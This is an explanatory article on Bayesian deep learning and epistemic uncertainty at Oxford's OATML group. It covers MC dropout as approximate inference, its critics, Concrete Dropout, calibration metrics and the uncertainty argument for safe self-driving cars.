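# Bayesian deep learning and epistemic uncertainty as a safety programme at Oxford's OATML group

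## Uncertainty in neural networks and the group that studied it

Bayesian deep learning applies Bayesian statistics to neural networks so that each prediction comes with an estimate of its reliability. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training sets those weights so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, and therefore a single answer to each input. A Bayesian treatment keeps many settings of the weights that fit the examples about equally well. If those settings give different answers to the same input, the examples were not enough to determine the answer.

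The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), led by the computer scientist Yarin Gal, has developed such methods since 2017. The group argues for them largely on safety grounds. A doctor who acts on a model's diagnosis, or an engineer who uses a model to drive a car, needs a warning when an input falls outside what the training examples covered. The recurring phrase in this literature, that a model should "know what it does not know", refers to the measurable property of having high uncertainty estimates on the inputs it gets wrong.

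### What a softmax output measures

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for class k. With scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. Training raises the number for the correct label on each example, and where examples are plentiful, the result can properly be called a probability. If half the blurry photographs of a certain kind show cats and half show dogs, a network minimises its training error by outputting about 0.5 for each.

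That pressure disappears away from the training examples. Softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of −10 for cat and −12 for dog also give 0.88 and 0.12, and the network can label an image that resembles neither animal as a cat with fairly high confidence. It also cannot answer "neither", because the outputs must sum to one over the listed classes. In a blog post from his time as a doctoral student, Gal (2015) gave the example of a person who has seen only cats and dogs and has to label an ostrich as one or the other. That person should answer with very low confidence, but no training example makes a softmax classifier do so.

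A network's confidence tends to increase as inputs move farther from the training data, even without more evidence for the prediction. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or a linear function of their input, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. Along a straight line leading away from the data, the input eventually enters a final linear piece and stays there, so the gap between two class scores usually keeps growing. With two classes, increasing the gap from 2 to 20 raises the softmax output for the higher-scoring class from 0.88 to 0.999999998.

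Gal's post gives an idealised example with two classes and a point far from the training data. Passing only the network's best single guess at the underlying function through the softmax puts the point in class 1 with probability 1. Passing a distribution of plausible functions through the softmax and averaging the results gives a probability of 0.5.

Averaging scores before applying softmax can give a very different result from averaging after it. Suppose two functions fit the training data equally well, and that at the distant point the score gap in favour of class 1 is +12 under one function and −4 under the other. The average gap is +4, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.98 for class 1. Applying softmax to each function separately gives 0.99999 and 0.02, which average to 0.51.

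### Bayesian prediction

Bayesian statistics supplies a rule for deciding which functions belong in that average and with what weight. It starts from a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w before any data arrive; a common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. The training data D then reweight it. Settings of w under which the observed labels were probable gain, the others lose, and the result is the posterior:

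p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can exactly compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, or the denominator p(D), which is an integral over the same weights. Researchers therefore sample weight settings from an approximation to the posterior, run the input through the network with each setting, and average the outputs. Most technical disputes in this field concern how good the approximation is.

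Even with a better approximation, the posterior's uncertainty far from the training data depends largely on the prior. Near that data, the posterior reflects what was observed, but farther away many functions remain possible. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a model that predicts a car's steering angle from its position on the road. Many hypotheses agree with the truth on the road but differ from it off the road, where no driving data was recorded. A Bayesian average over them shows that they differ, but the size of the difference depends on the modeller's assumptions.

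The idea of putting probability distributions over a neural network's weights was old by 2015. Tishby, Levin and Solla did so in 1989, Denker and LeCun worked on similar lines in 1991, and MacKay and then Neal developed the approach in the first half of the 1990s. A network with infinitely many randomly distributed weights becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that statisticians already used for its error bars. According to Gal, the practical versions had not caught on because they were hard to work with and often needed many more parameters. He proposed that dropout, a training technique already in wide use, could supply the samples without extra training computation.

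### Two kinds of uncertainty and how to separate them

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Henning's steering example contains both. Where a road forks, about half the drivers in the middle lane go left and half go right. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more recordings would not change the split. A model that outputs a single steering value might average the two and steer into the divider. On a stretch of road that no one has driven, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a few recordings would reduce it.

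The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one measures. A coin toss is 50/50 to someone who does not observe how the coin leaves the hand, so their uncertainty is aleatoric. If they recorded the throw exactly, the outcome would follow from mechanics, and any remaining doubt would be epistemic because it would concern physics they could learn.

The standard way to put numbers on the distinction uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

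H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

For two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has probability 1, to 1 bit, when the classes are equally likely. Take several networks sampled from the posterior and an input x. The predictive entropy is the entropy of their averaged prediction, and it serves as the measure of total uncertainty. The expected entropy is the average of the networks' individual entropies. What is left over is the mutual information between the label and the weights:

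total = expected entropy + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the sampled networks disagree. It is never negative, because averaging distributions can only spread them out. It also equals how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the true label of x, which is why researchers use it to choose examples for labelling, under the name BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) score.

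Four pairs of sampled networks on a two-class input show how the parts move.

| Outputs of the two networks | Averaged prediction | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 bits | 0.73 bits | 0.15 bits |
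| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both networks output (0.5, 0.5), both represent the input as ambiguous, and on the usual reading the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. When they output (1, 0) and (0, 1), each assigns full probability to a different class, so the whole bit is epistemic and a label for this input would rule one of them out. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, so a user who saw only the average could not tell them apart. The method can fail when both networks output (1, 0). If the input is an ostrich and both networks happen to classify it as a cat, every uncertainty measure is zero. Sampling networks helps only to the extent that their predictions differ on inputs the training data don't cover.

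Researchers dispute the usual reading of expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), several of whom have ties to the Oxford group, argue that such quantities can be poor estimators of what people take them to measure.

### How researchers test an uncertainty estimate

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence, about 90 in 100 should be right; if only 70 are, the model is overconfident. ERR Novaator's *Uus meetod viib närvivõrgu enesekindluse tegeliku täpsusega kooskõlla*, an Estonian report on Markus Kängsepp's doctoral work at the University of Tartu, describes the usual check. Researchers sort predictions into bands, such as 80–90% confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each band, and combine the gaps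 into one figure, the expected calibration error. This figure can make a model look better calibrated than it is, since overconfidence at one end of a band can cancel underconfidence at the other. It also holds only for the kind of data used to compute it.

A calibrated model can still be useless for picking out errors. If a model is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

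Selective prediction means answering only when uncertainty is low and passing the rest to a person, which in medicine is called referral. It depends on the model being more uncertain about the answers it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model reads ten scans and gets two wrong. If a clinic refers the three most uncertain scans to a specialist and both errors are among them, the remaining seven readings are all correct. If the uncertainty scores were unrelated to the errors, the remaining seven would on average have the original error rate. Referral can also help when the uncertainty is aleatoric. Henning describes a camera that cannot distinguish dust from an impurity at its fixed angle. More labels would not help the model, but a person can turn the part over and look again.

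An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data, such as the ostrich or a scan from a machine that the training hospital did not own. Whether an input is OOD is a separate question from whether the model misclassifies it. For example, a model may read the new machine's scans well but fail on a hard case from the machine it was trained on.

To judge how well a score separates two kinds of case, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The positives may be OOD inputs or wrong answers, depending on the test. For example, if three OOD images have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and three familiar images have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are nine pairs of an OOD image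 and a familiar one. The OOD image scores higher in all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

The measure depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so dividing every score by ten doesn't change it. It also ignores how rare OOD inputs are, which matters a good deal in deployment. Suppose a detector flags 90% of OOD inputs and 10% of familiar ones, which most papers would count as good. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, it raises 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

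### From Cambridge to Oxford

The work began in Cambridge, where Gal took his doctorate in the machine learning group under Zoubin Ghahramani. He had spent several years on Gaussian processes, which give error bars with their predictions. In a 2015 post, he described his discomfort on moving to deep networks, where he could not tell whether a model "was making sensible predictions or just guessing at random". He and Ghahramani wrote their first dropout papers at Cambridge. Gal moved to Oxford after a research fellowship at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, and the earliest members on OATML's *Group Members* list date from 2017.

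Ten of the people on that list recur in the work that followed.

| Member | Tie to the group | Main subject here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Doctoral student, later senior research fellow, 2017–2025 | Approximate inference, semantic entropy |
| Tim G. J. Rudner | Doctoral student, 2017–2024 | Medical benchmarks |
| Andreas Kirsch | Doctoral student, 2018–2023 | Active learning |
| Joost van Amersfoort | Doctoral student, 2018–2023 | Single-pass uncertainty |
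| Angelos Filos | Doctoral student, 2018–2023 | Tests on eye disease and driving |
| Jishnu Mukhoti | Associate member, 2019–2024 | Single-pass uncertainty |
| Jannik Kossen | Doctoral student, 2020–2024 | Semantic entropy |
| Neil Band | Master's student by research, 2020–2022 | Medical benchmarks |
| Freddie Bickford Smith | Associate member since 2020 | Active learning, critique of the two-way split |
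| Lorenz Kuhn | Doctoral student, 2021–2024 | Semantic entropy |

The group's membership is loosely defined. The Oxford statistician Tom Rainforth also supervised Kossen, and OATML's *Freddie Bickford Smith* page lists Rainforth and Adam Foster, not Gal, as the people he works with. Mukhoti divided his time between Gal and Philip Torr, according to OATML's *Jishnu Mukhoti* page. Nine of the ten have left. Farquhar has worked on DeepMind's safety team since 2022, according to OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar* page. Rudner went to New York University the same year, and by October 2025 OATML listed him as a visiting speaker from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

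Gal is Professor of Machine Learning at Oxford, Tutorial Fellow in Computer Science at Christ Church and a Turing AI Fellow. OATML's *Yarin Gal* page also lists him as Expert Advisor to the British government's AI Security Institute, but the institute's own *Yarin Gal* page gives his title as Research Director. His government work began in September 2023, when, according to OATML's *News*, he became Director of Research at the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, where he also founded the Safeguards team.

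Much of the safety research the group has since published does not use uncertainty estimates. It includes a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, a public contest in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on such agents, and a study of filtering dangerous material out of a language model's training text. The group also continues to work on uncertainty, most recently in a June 2026 paper by Lin Li, Gal and colleagues on rejecting hallucinated passages while a language model writes long answers.

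## Dropout read as approximate Bayesian inference, 2015–2016

Srivastava and co-workers described dropout in 2014 as a training technique that stops a neural network from fitting its examples too closely. Each time the network processes a training example, the algorithm keeps each unit with probability p and sets the output of the others to zero, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit. After training, the usual practice is to keep every unit and multiply the weights by p to compensate. The network then always gives the same output for the same input.

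Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, first posted in 2015, argued that training with dropout already amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, and that switching dropout off after training discards an uncertainty estimate. Some papers in this literature use p for the probability of keeping a unit, and others use it for the probability of dropping one. Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, and the dropout rate is 1 − p.

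### From dropped units to random weights

Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting to zero all the weights that lead out of it. Take a layer with two inputs whose weight matrix M has the rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3). For the input (1, 1) it outputs (1, 3.5). If dropout removes the second input, the output becomes (2, 0.5). A layer that receives both inputs but has the weight rows (2, 0) and (0.5, 0) gives exactly the same result. One can therefore describe dropout as leaving the units alone and drawing the weights at random:

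W = M · diag(z), with each z_j equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Multiplying M by diag(z) sets column j of M to zero whenever z_j is 0. Training adjusts M, while the z's are sampled at random. A layer with K inputs has 2^K possible weight matrices, each a copy of M with some columns set to zero. Across all layers, dropout defines a probability distribution q(ω) over the network's weights ω, and each training step samples from it.

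### Why the usual loss is a variational objective

A Bayesian would like q to resemble the posterior. Variational inference is the standard way of arranging this: choose a manageable family of distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log [q(ω) / p(ω | D)], which is zero when the two distributions agree. Nobody can compute it directly, because it contains the unknown posterior, but substituting Bayes' rule splits it into three parts:

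KL(q ‖ p(ω | D)) = −∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q ‖ p(ω)) + log p(Y | X)

X and Y are the training inputs and labels. The last term does not depend on q, so it does not affect the search. The integral is small when weights sampled from q give the observed labels high probability, and KL(q ‖ p(ω)) is small when q is close to the prior.

The integral is a sum of N terms, one for each training example, and each term is an average over all possible patterns of dropped units. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each average with a single random draw. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, and it equals the loss that dropout training already computes, which is the ordinary loss on one example with one fresh pattern of dropped units.

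The prior on each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 1/l², where l is the prior length-scale. A large l expresses a belief that the function is smooth. With this prior, KL(q ‖ p(ω)) is approximately, up to a constant, the sum over layers of (p l²/2)‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, plus a similar term for the biases (the constants added to each unit's input). Most practitioners already used a penalty on squared weights, called weight decay.

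In regression, where the network predicts a number, the remaining ingredient is the noise. Suppose each label is normally distributed around the network's output ŷ with variance 1/τ. The quantity τ is called the precision. Then −log p(y | x, ω) is (τ/2)(y − ŷ)² plus a constant, and dividing the whole objective by τN gives

(1/N) Σ_n ½(y_n − ŷ_n)² + Σ_layers (p l² / 2τN) ‖M‖²

This is an average error plus weight decay, which is the loss that people who train with dropout minimise. The two coincide when the weight-decay coefficient λ equals p l²/(2τN). Solving for the precision gives the identity

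τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

In classification, the softmax loss replaces the squared error and τ is 1. Anyone who had trained a network with dropout and weight decay had therefore unknowingly been minimising this objective, so the method applied to existing networks.

Gal and Ghahramani state their result for a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each feeds the next. Each layer's hidden units approximate its covariance function, which determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Different kinds of unit correspond to different covariance functions, so the choice of unit affects how the uncertainty changes away from the data.

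### Prediction with dropout left on

At test time the method, which they named MC dropout (MC for Monte Carlo), keeps dropping units at random. The user runs the same input through the network T times. The average of the T outputs is the prediction, and its variance is

sample variance of the T outputs + 1/τ

The sample variance measures how much the randomly thinned networks disagree and is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the inverse precision 1/τ, the assumed noise in the labels, which is the same for every input in this version.

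Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, with p = 0.9, l = 0.1 and λ = 0.000001. The identity gives τ = 0.009 / 0.002 = 4.5, so 1/τ is 0.22. If five passes return 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.1, their mean is 2.1 and their variance is 0.04. The predictive variance is therefore 0.26, which is a standard deviation of about 0.5, and noise accounts for about 85% of that variance. For a classifier, the user averages the softmax outputs and computes measures such as the predictive entropy from the same passes.

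The passes are independent, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel in the time of a single pass, though the total computation still grows with the number of passes, T. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean.

### The first experiments

They first trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii and tested how they extrapolated beyond the end of the record. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. None of them reproduced the yearly cycle. At a point well outside the data, the network with dropout switched off predicted the average of the series, which was plainly wrong, with no indication of uncertainty. With MC dropout the prediction was still wrong, but the standard deviation had increased,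 as it did for a Gaussian process fitted to the same data.

The uncertainty band kept widening with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, whose output is zero or linear, but stayed bounded in the network with TanH units, whose output levels off. The plot for the TanH network had to show eight standard deviations where the others showed two. The strength of the warning a user gets far from the data therefore depends on the choice of units, which is usually made for other reasons.

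Gal and Ghahramani tested classification by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.5, then showing it an image of the digit 1 at twelve successive rotations. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes on the images classified as 5, the scores for the competing classes overlapped, and the softmax output for a single class covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. This high uncertainty is desirable, but the test used only one digit and did not measure how often high uncertainty coincided with errors. The network also used dropout only before its last fully connected layer, as was customary, although the derivation assumes it before every weight layer.

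The regression benchmarks were more demanding. Gal and Ghahramani took ten public data sets, from 308 yacht hulls to 515,345 songs, and copied the set-up of José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams, who had published a specialised Bayesian method called probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) in 2015. They compared dropout with PBP and with a variational method (VI) that Graves had published in 2011. Each network was small, with 50 hidden units, and the dropout rates were only 0.05 or 0.005. Most results are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data. They report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better, and the predictive log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true value. A higher log-likelihood is better, and a confident wrong prediction is penalised heavily.

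| Data set (examples) | RMSE: VI | PBP | Dropout | Log-likelihood: VI | PBP | Dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics (308) | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Boston Housing (506) | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Protein Structure (45,730) | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Year Prediction (515,345) | 9.034 | 8.879 | 8.849 | −3.622 | −3.603 | −3.588 |

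Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten sets, but its margins over PBP were often narrow. On Boston Housing, dropout's error was 2.97 and PBP's was 3.01, each with a standard error of nearly 0.2. Without dropout, the Boston experiment gave an error of 3.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.59, close to PBP's result, so the random passes accounted for the improvement on that set. Training ten times longer raised dropout's log-likelihood to −2.39.

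These figures are evidence about total uncertainty on familiar data. Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that gave the best log-likelihood on held-out examples, and a well-chosen τ can produce a good score even if the spread between passes reflects little of what the network has not learned. The test examples also came from the same data sets as the training examples.

Their last experiment used the spread to make decisions. A simulated agent moved through a two-dimensional world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones. The standard agent followed an epsilon-greedy rule, usually taking the action that looked best and occasionally a random one. The dropout agent used Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and takes the best action under it. With dropout, a single pass draws a model. After an initial period of random moves, the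 dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while the standard agent took 175. The dropout agent then seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani explained that it was still sampling random moves, while the standard agent was only exploiting what it had learned.

### Whether the spread shrinks as data accumulate

An agent that has tried the same action thousands of times should no longer be unsure about it. Ian Osband, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued that an agent using dropout with a fixed rate does not become more certain in this way.

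In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove a lemma that, for any network, loss and dropout rate, duplicating every training example leaves the distribution of dropout outputs unchanged. This is because training minimises an average over the data, which stays the same when every item appears twice. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, and it does hold the weight-decay coefficient λ fixed, whereas on the Bayesian reading λ should fall as the number of training examples rises. Lowering λ changes the fitted weights a little but does not change the dropout rate.

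A model with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the data follow y = 2x, training settles on m = 2, and the keep probability is 0.9. Each pass uses a weight of 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At x = 1, the variance of the output is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36. This variance doesn't depend on the number of data points, so it is the same after ten observations as after ten thousand.

Gal had worked through the general linear case in the *Deep Insights* chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016). He assumed noise of variance 1 and a standard normal prior, for which the exact posterior is known, and derived the weights that dropout training would find. If all N observations lie at x = 1, his formulas give an exact posterior variance of 1/(N + 1) and a fitted weight m of 2N/(N + 1), slightly below 2 because of the prior. The variance of the function's value at x =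 1 is as follows.

| Observations at x = 1 | Exact posterior | Dropout, p fixed at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.36 |

The dropout variance starts too small, because the prior holds the weight near zero, and it grows as the weight approaches 2, when it should shrink.

Two years before the lemma, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) reported what looks like the opposite fault, too little spread, in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. They fitted networks to twenty noisy points with a gap in the middle and compared dropout with the bootstrap, which trains several networks on resampled copies of the data. In the gap, the dropout network's average prediction went far outside the range of the data. Where there were data, its uncertainty fell almost to zero, even though the points were noisy. They noted that this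 might not be a failure to approximate a Gaussian process, since any method that assumes the same noise everywhere could have the same problem. Dropout can give too much spread in one case and too little in the other because, with a fixed rate, the spread depends on the rate and the fitted weights, neither of which is a measure of the amount of evidence.

### Whether dropout changes the model

A different criticism concerns the shape of q. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found a flaw in the objective that Ghahramani had helped to derive. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, but a posterior that comes from a normal prior spreads its probability continuously and so gives any finite set probability zero. This makes the ratio of the two distributions undefined, so the KL divergence that dropout training was supposed to minimise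 is undefined too.

Gal knew of the difficulty and worked around it by replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution, or by using a discrete prior. *Deep Insights* notes that with the narrow distributions, a constant in the objective diverges as their width goes to zero, so the objective cannot be used to tune other settings. Hron and colleagues proved that both workarounds are special cases of a wider class of limits, all leading to a single objective that they named the quasi-KL divergence. The training loss can therefore still be justified, but on different grounds from the original ones.

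Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues took this point further in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021). They work on medical imaging, where MC dropout had become common. They tested it on a problem with a known answer, in which the true function was a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps, with weights drawn from a normal distribution and noise of a known size. Dropout either keeps or drops each weight, so it could produce only 2^10 = 1,024 functions. None of them was the true function, and the dropout posterior therefore gave the true model probability zero. Its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a simple approximation that gives each weight its own independent normal distribution.

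They also objected that each of the 1,024 functions uses the fitted weights with some set to zero, whatever the data look like. Dropout therefore always yields a posterior with many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has only one. They read MC dropout as a crude treatment of a different model, in which every weight has an on/off switch. The method finds one best value for each weight, then samples the switches from their prior probabilities, which the data never update.

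The zero-probability criticism is perhaps less damaging than it sounds. Any method that stores a finite number of networks, including deep ensembles, has the same property, and a doctor or driver relies on the predictions, not the weights. However, an ensemble's members can settle on different solutions when the data allow it, whereas dropout's alternatives are all thinned copies of one network. The test also used a linear model with ten weights, so it has no direct bearing on how well dropout flags errors in a large image classifier.

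### Fitting the dropout rate

The reply to Osband is that the dropout rate should be optimised along with M, because in the variational reading the keep probability p is also part of q. For the linear case, *Deep Insights* proves that if every input carries some signal, the best p tends to 1 as the data grow without limit. Dropout then disappears and the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point, as it should.

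Before 2017, researchers chose dropout rates by training a separate network for each candidate value, which takes a lot of computation for large networks and is impractical for an agent that keeps collecting data. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall made the rate adjustable during ordinary training. They acknowledge that a fixed rate is a defect for representing uncertainty, because the network can then reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, and a network with zero weights cannot fit the data.

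Their objective keeps a term that the original derivation could ignore. For a layer with K inputs, the distance from the prior is approximately

(p l²/2) ‖M‖² − K · H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of a single keep-or-drop decision, and it is largest at p = 0.5. With p fixed, the term is constant and does not affect training. When p can vary, the term pushes the layer towards dropping half its units, and this effect is stronger in wider layers. The objective divides the whole expression by N, so the effect weakens as data accumulate, and fitting the data then lowers the dropout rate.

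A keep-or-drop decision is all or nothing, so training cannot compute how a small change in the rate would change the loss. Gal and colleagues replace the decision with a smooth imitation, the Concrete distribution. With r for the dropout rate and u for a random number between 0 and 1, they compute

z̃ = sigmoid( (1/t) · [log(r/(1 − r)) + log(u/(1 − u))] )

and multiply the unit's output by 1 − z̃. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature t, which their code sets to 0.1, controls how sharply. With r = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z̃ of practically 0 and the unit stays. A draw of u = 0.95 gives 0.999 and the unit is all but gone. Because z̃ varies smoothly with r, training can adjust r along with the weights.

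They first tested it on data from y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units and between 10 and 10,000 points. The epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew, and the estimated noise approached the true value of 1. The fitted dropout rates started near 0.5 and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. That is direct evidence against reading Osband's lemma as a limit on dropout in general. Somewhat oddly, the network still dropped a fifth or more of its units with 10,000 observations of a straight line.

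On larger problems the fitted rates matched hand-tuned ones or did slightly better. Accuracy on MNIST was 98.6% with either method. On CamVid, which requires labelling every pixel in road scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 65.8% without dropout, at best 67.2% with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2, and at best 67.4% with fitted rates, which also improved calibration. When an agent learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, the fitted rates and the epistemic uncertainty both fell from episode to episode, and the total reward equalled that of an earlier agent with a fixed rate of 0.1. Fitting the rates added almost no computation to training and could save weeks of hand-tuning.

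These experiments do not measure whether the uncertainty falls at the right speed. Osband and colleagues note in a footnote that fitting the rate improves the approximation in the limit, but does not guarantee how fast it converges or how close it is to exact inference. The one-weight example shows that the gap can be large. When Gal's linear objective chooses p as well as m, the variance is 0.20 after one observation, where the exact posterior has 0.50, and 0.02 after three, where the exact value is 0.25. After ten observations the fitted keep probability is about 0.99999999 and the variance is 0.00000004, against an exact 0.09. Dropout never became confident with a fixed rate and becomes certain almost at once with a fitted one, because a choice between 0 and m approximates a bell curve around 2 poorly. A wide network behaves less abruptly, as the rates of 0.2 to 0.4 show, because its signal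 does not pass through one weight and the entropy term counts for more.

Fitting also assumes that a better value of the objective means better predictions. Gal and Mark van der Wilk tested this in the thesis on networks with four hidden layers. With the noise precision set to 20 or 50, the objective and the test log-likelihood rose and fell together across dropout rates. With a precision of 10, the objective was best at a rate of 0.5, although the network without dropout predicted better. The two measures matched again only with a thousand times as much data. Gal offered several possible explanations, including that the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation. Le Folgoc and colleagues proposed a similar reading five years later.

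Their objection still partly holds after the dropout rate is fitted. Concrete Dropout lets the data influence the on/off switches, but only through one probability per layer. Dropout still samples thinned copies of a single network, and adjusting p changes how often each copy is sampled but not where the copies lie in weight space. Judging how much this affects a large network's predictions would require comparing them with those of a near-exact posterior, which Gal and colleagues did not do.

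## The argument that safe systems must know what they do not know, 2016–2018

While researchers were still disputing the quality of dropout's uncertainty, Gal and several Cambridge colleagues argued that safe systems could not do without such an estimate. They made the case most fully in a position paper on self-driving cars, *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* by McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017). Set out in steps, the argument runs:

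1. Deployed models meet inputs unlike those in their training data.
2. On some of these inputs they give wrong answers with high confidence.
3. Epistemic uncertainty measures how unfamiliar an input is.
4. A system with access to its own uncertainty can slow down, stop or hand over to a person.
5. Safe deployment therefore requires estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

Few people would dispute that cars on open roads meet unfamiliar inputs, though this is less true of a factory camera that inspects one part under constant light. The claim that networks make confident errors on such inputs is a stronger one. If a network's ordinary softmax confidence already falls on the inputs it gets wrong, a threshold on that confidence will catch them without Bayesian methods. Epistemic uncertainty tracks unfamiliarity only if the prior and the approximate posterior make the sampled networks disagree on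 unfamiliar inputs.

To act on its uncertainty estimate, a system needs a safer option than carrying on, enough time to take that option, and few enough false alarms that people leave the system switched on. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that a car built only to avoid collisions would never move. Handing over control also requires a person who is ready to take it. In 2019, the Oxford group began using eye scans to measure the gains from referring cases to people.

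Even if all this holds, it shows only that uncertainty estimates help. To show that safety requires them, one would also have to rule out other remedies, such as a more accurate model, another sensor, or a limit on where the system may operate. McAllister and colleagues ask whether researchers should work on a better uncertainty estimate or a better model, and concede that the two are hard to separate. The argument concerns systems that make mistakes, and whether it extends to misaligned systems is a separate question.

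### Uncertainty through the driving pipeline

McAllister and colleagues describe a car's software as three layers. Perception labels the objects in the scene, estimates their distances and locates the car. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. A laser scanner typically has a range of about 100 metres, so at 30 metres per second the predictions generally cover no more than 3.3 seconds. The decision layer then plans a route and a path.

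McAllister and colleagues proposed that each layer pass on a probability distribution instead of a single answer. They knew of no work on scene prediction that accepted uncertain inputs, although robotics researchers already produced probabilistic outputs. They suggested weighting each tracked object by the probability that it exists and spreading it over its possible locations. The decision layer would choose the action with the best expected result, which might be to move for a better view.

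"Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety: Advantages of Bayesian Deep Learning" (2017) uses a hypothetical intersection to illustrate the benefit of passing uncertainty between the layers of a self-driving system. An oncoming car is about to turn across the automated car's path. The automated car's perception layer detects the other car but misses its indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the perception layer passes on only its best guess, the prediction layer cannot foresee the turn. If it passes on probabilities, the prediction layer can estimate the chance that the other car will block the way, and the decision layer avoids the crash.

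Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car signalling in the turning lane turns 90% of the time, any other car turns 0.5% of the time, and an automated car should brake when the risk of a turn exceeds 1%. If the automated car treats "not signalling" as certain, it calculates a risk of 0.5% and drives on. If its perception system assigns a probability of 0.3 to "signalling", the risk is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.005, or about 27%, and it brakes. If the system assigns a probability of only 0.001, the risk is 0.6%, so the automated car drives on and crashes if the other car turns.

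The benefit therefore depends on how good the probability is. The example supports passing probabilities rather than hard labels down the pipeline, but it does not show that they must come from a distribution over weights, because an ordinary softmax network also produces probabilities.

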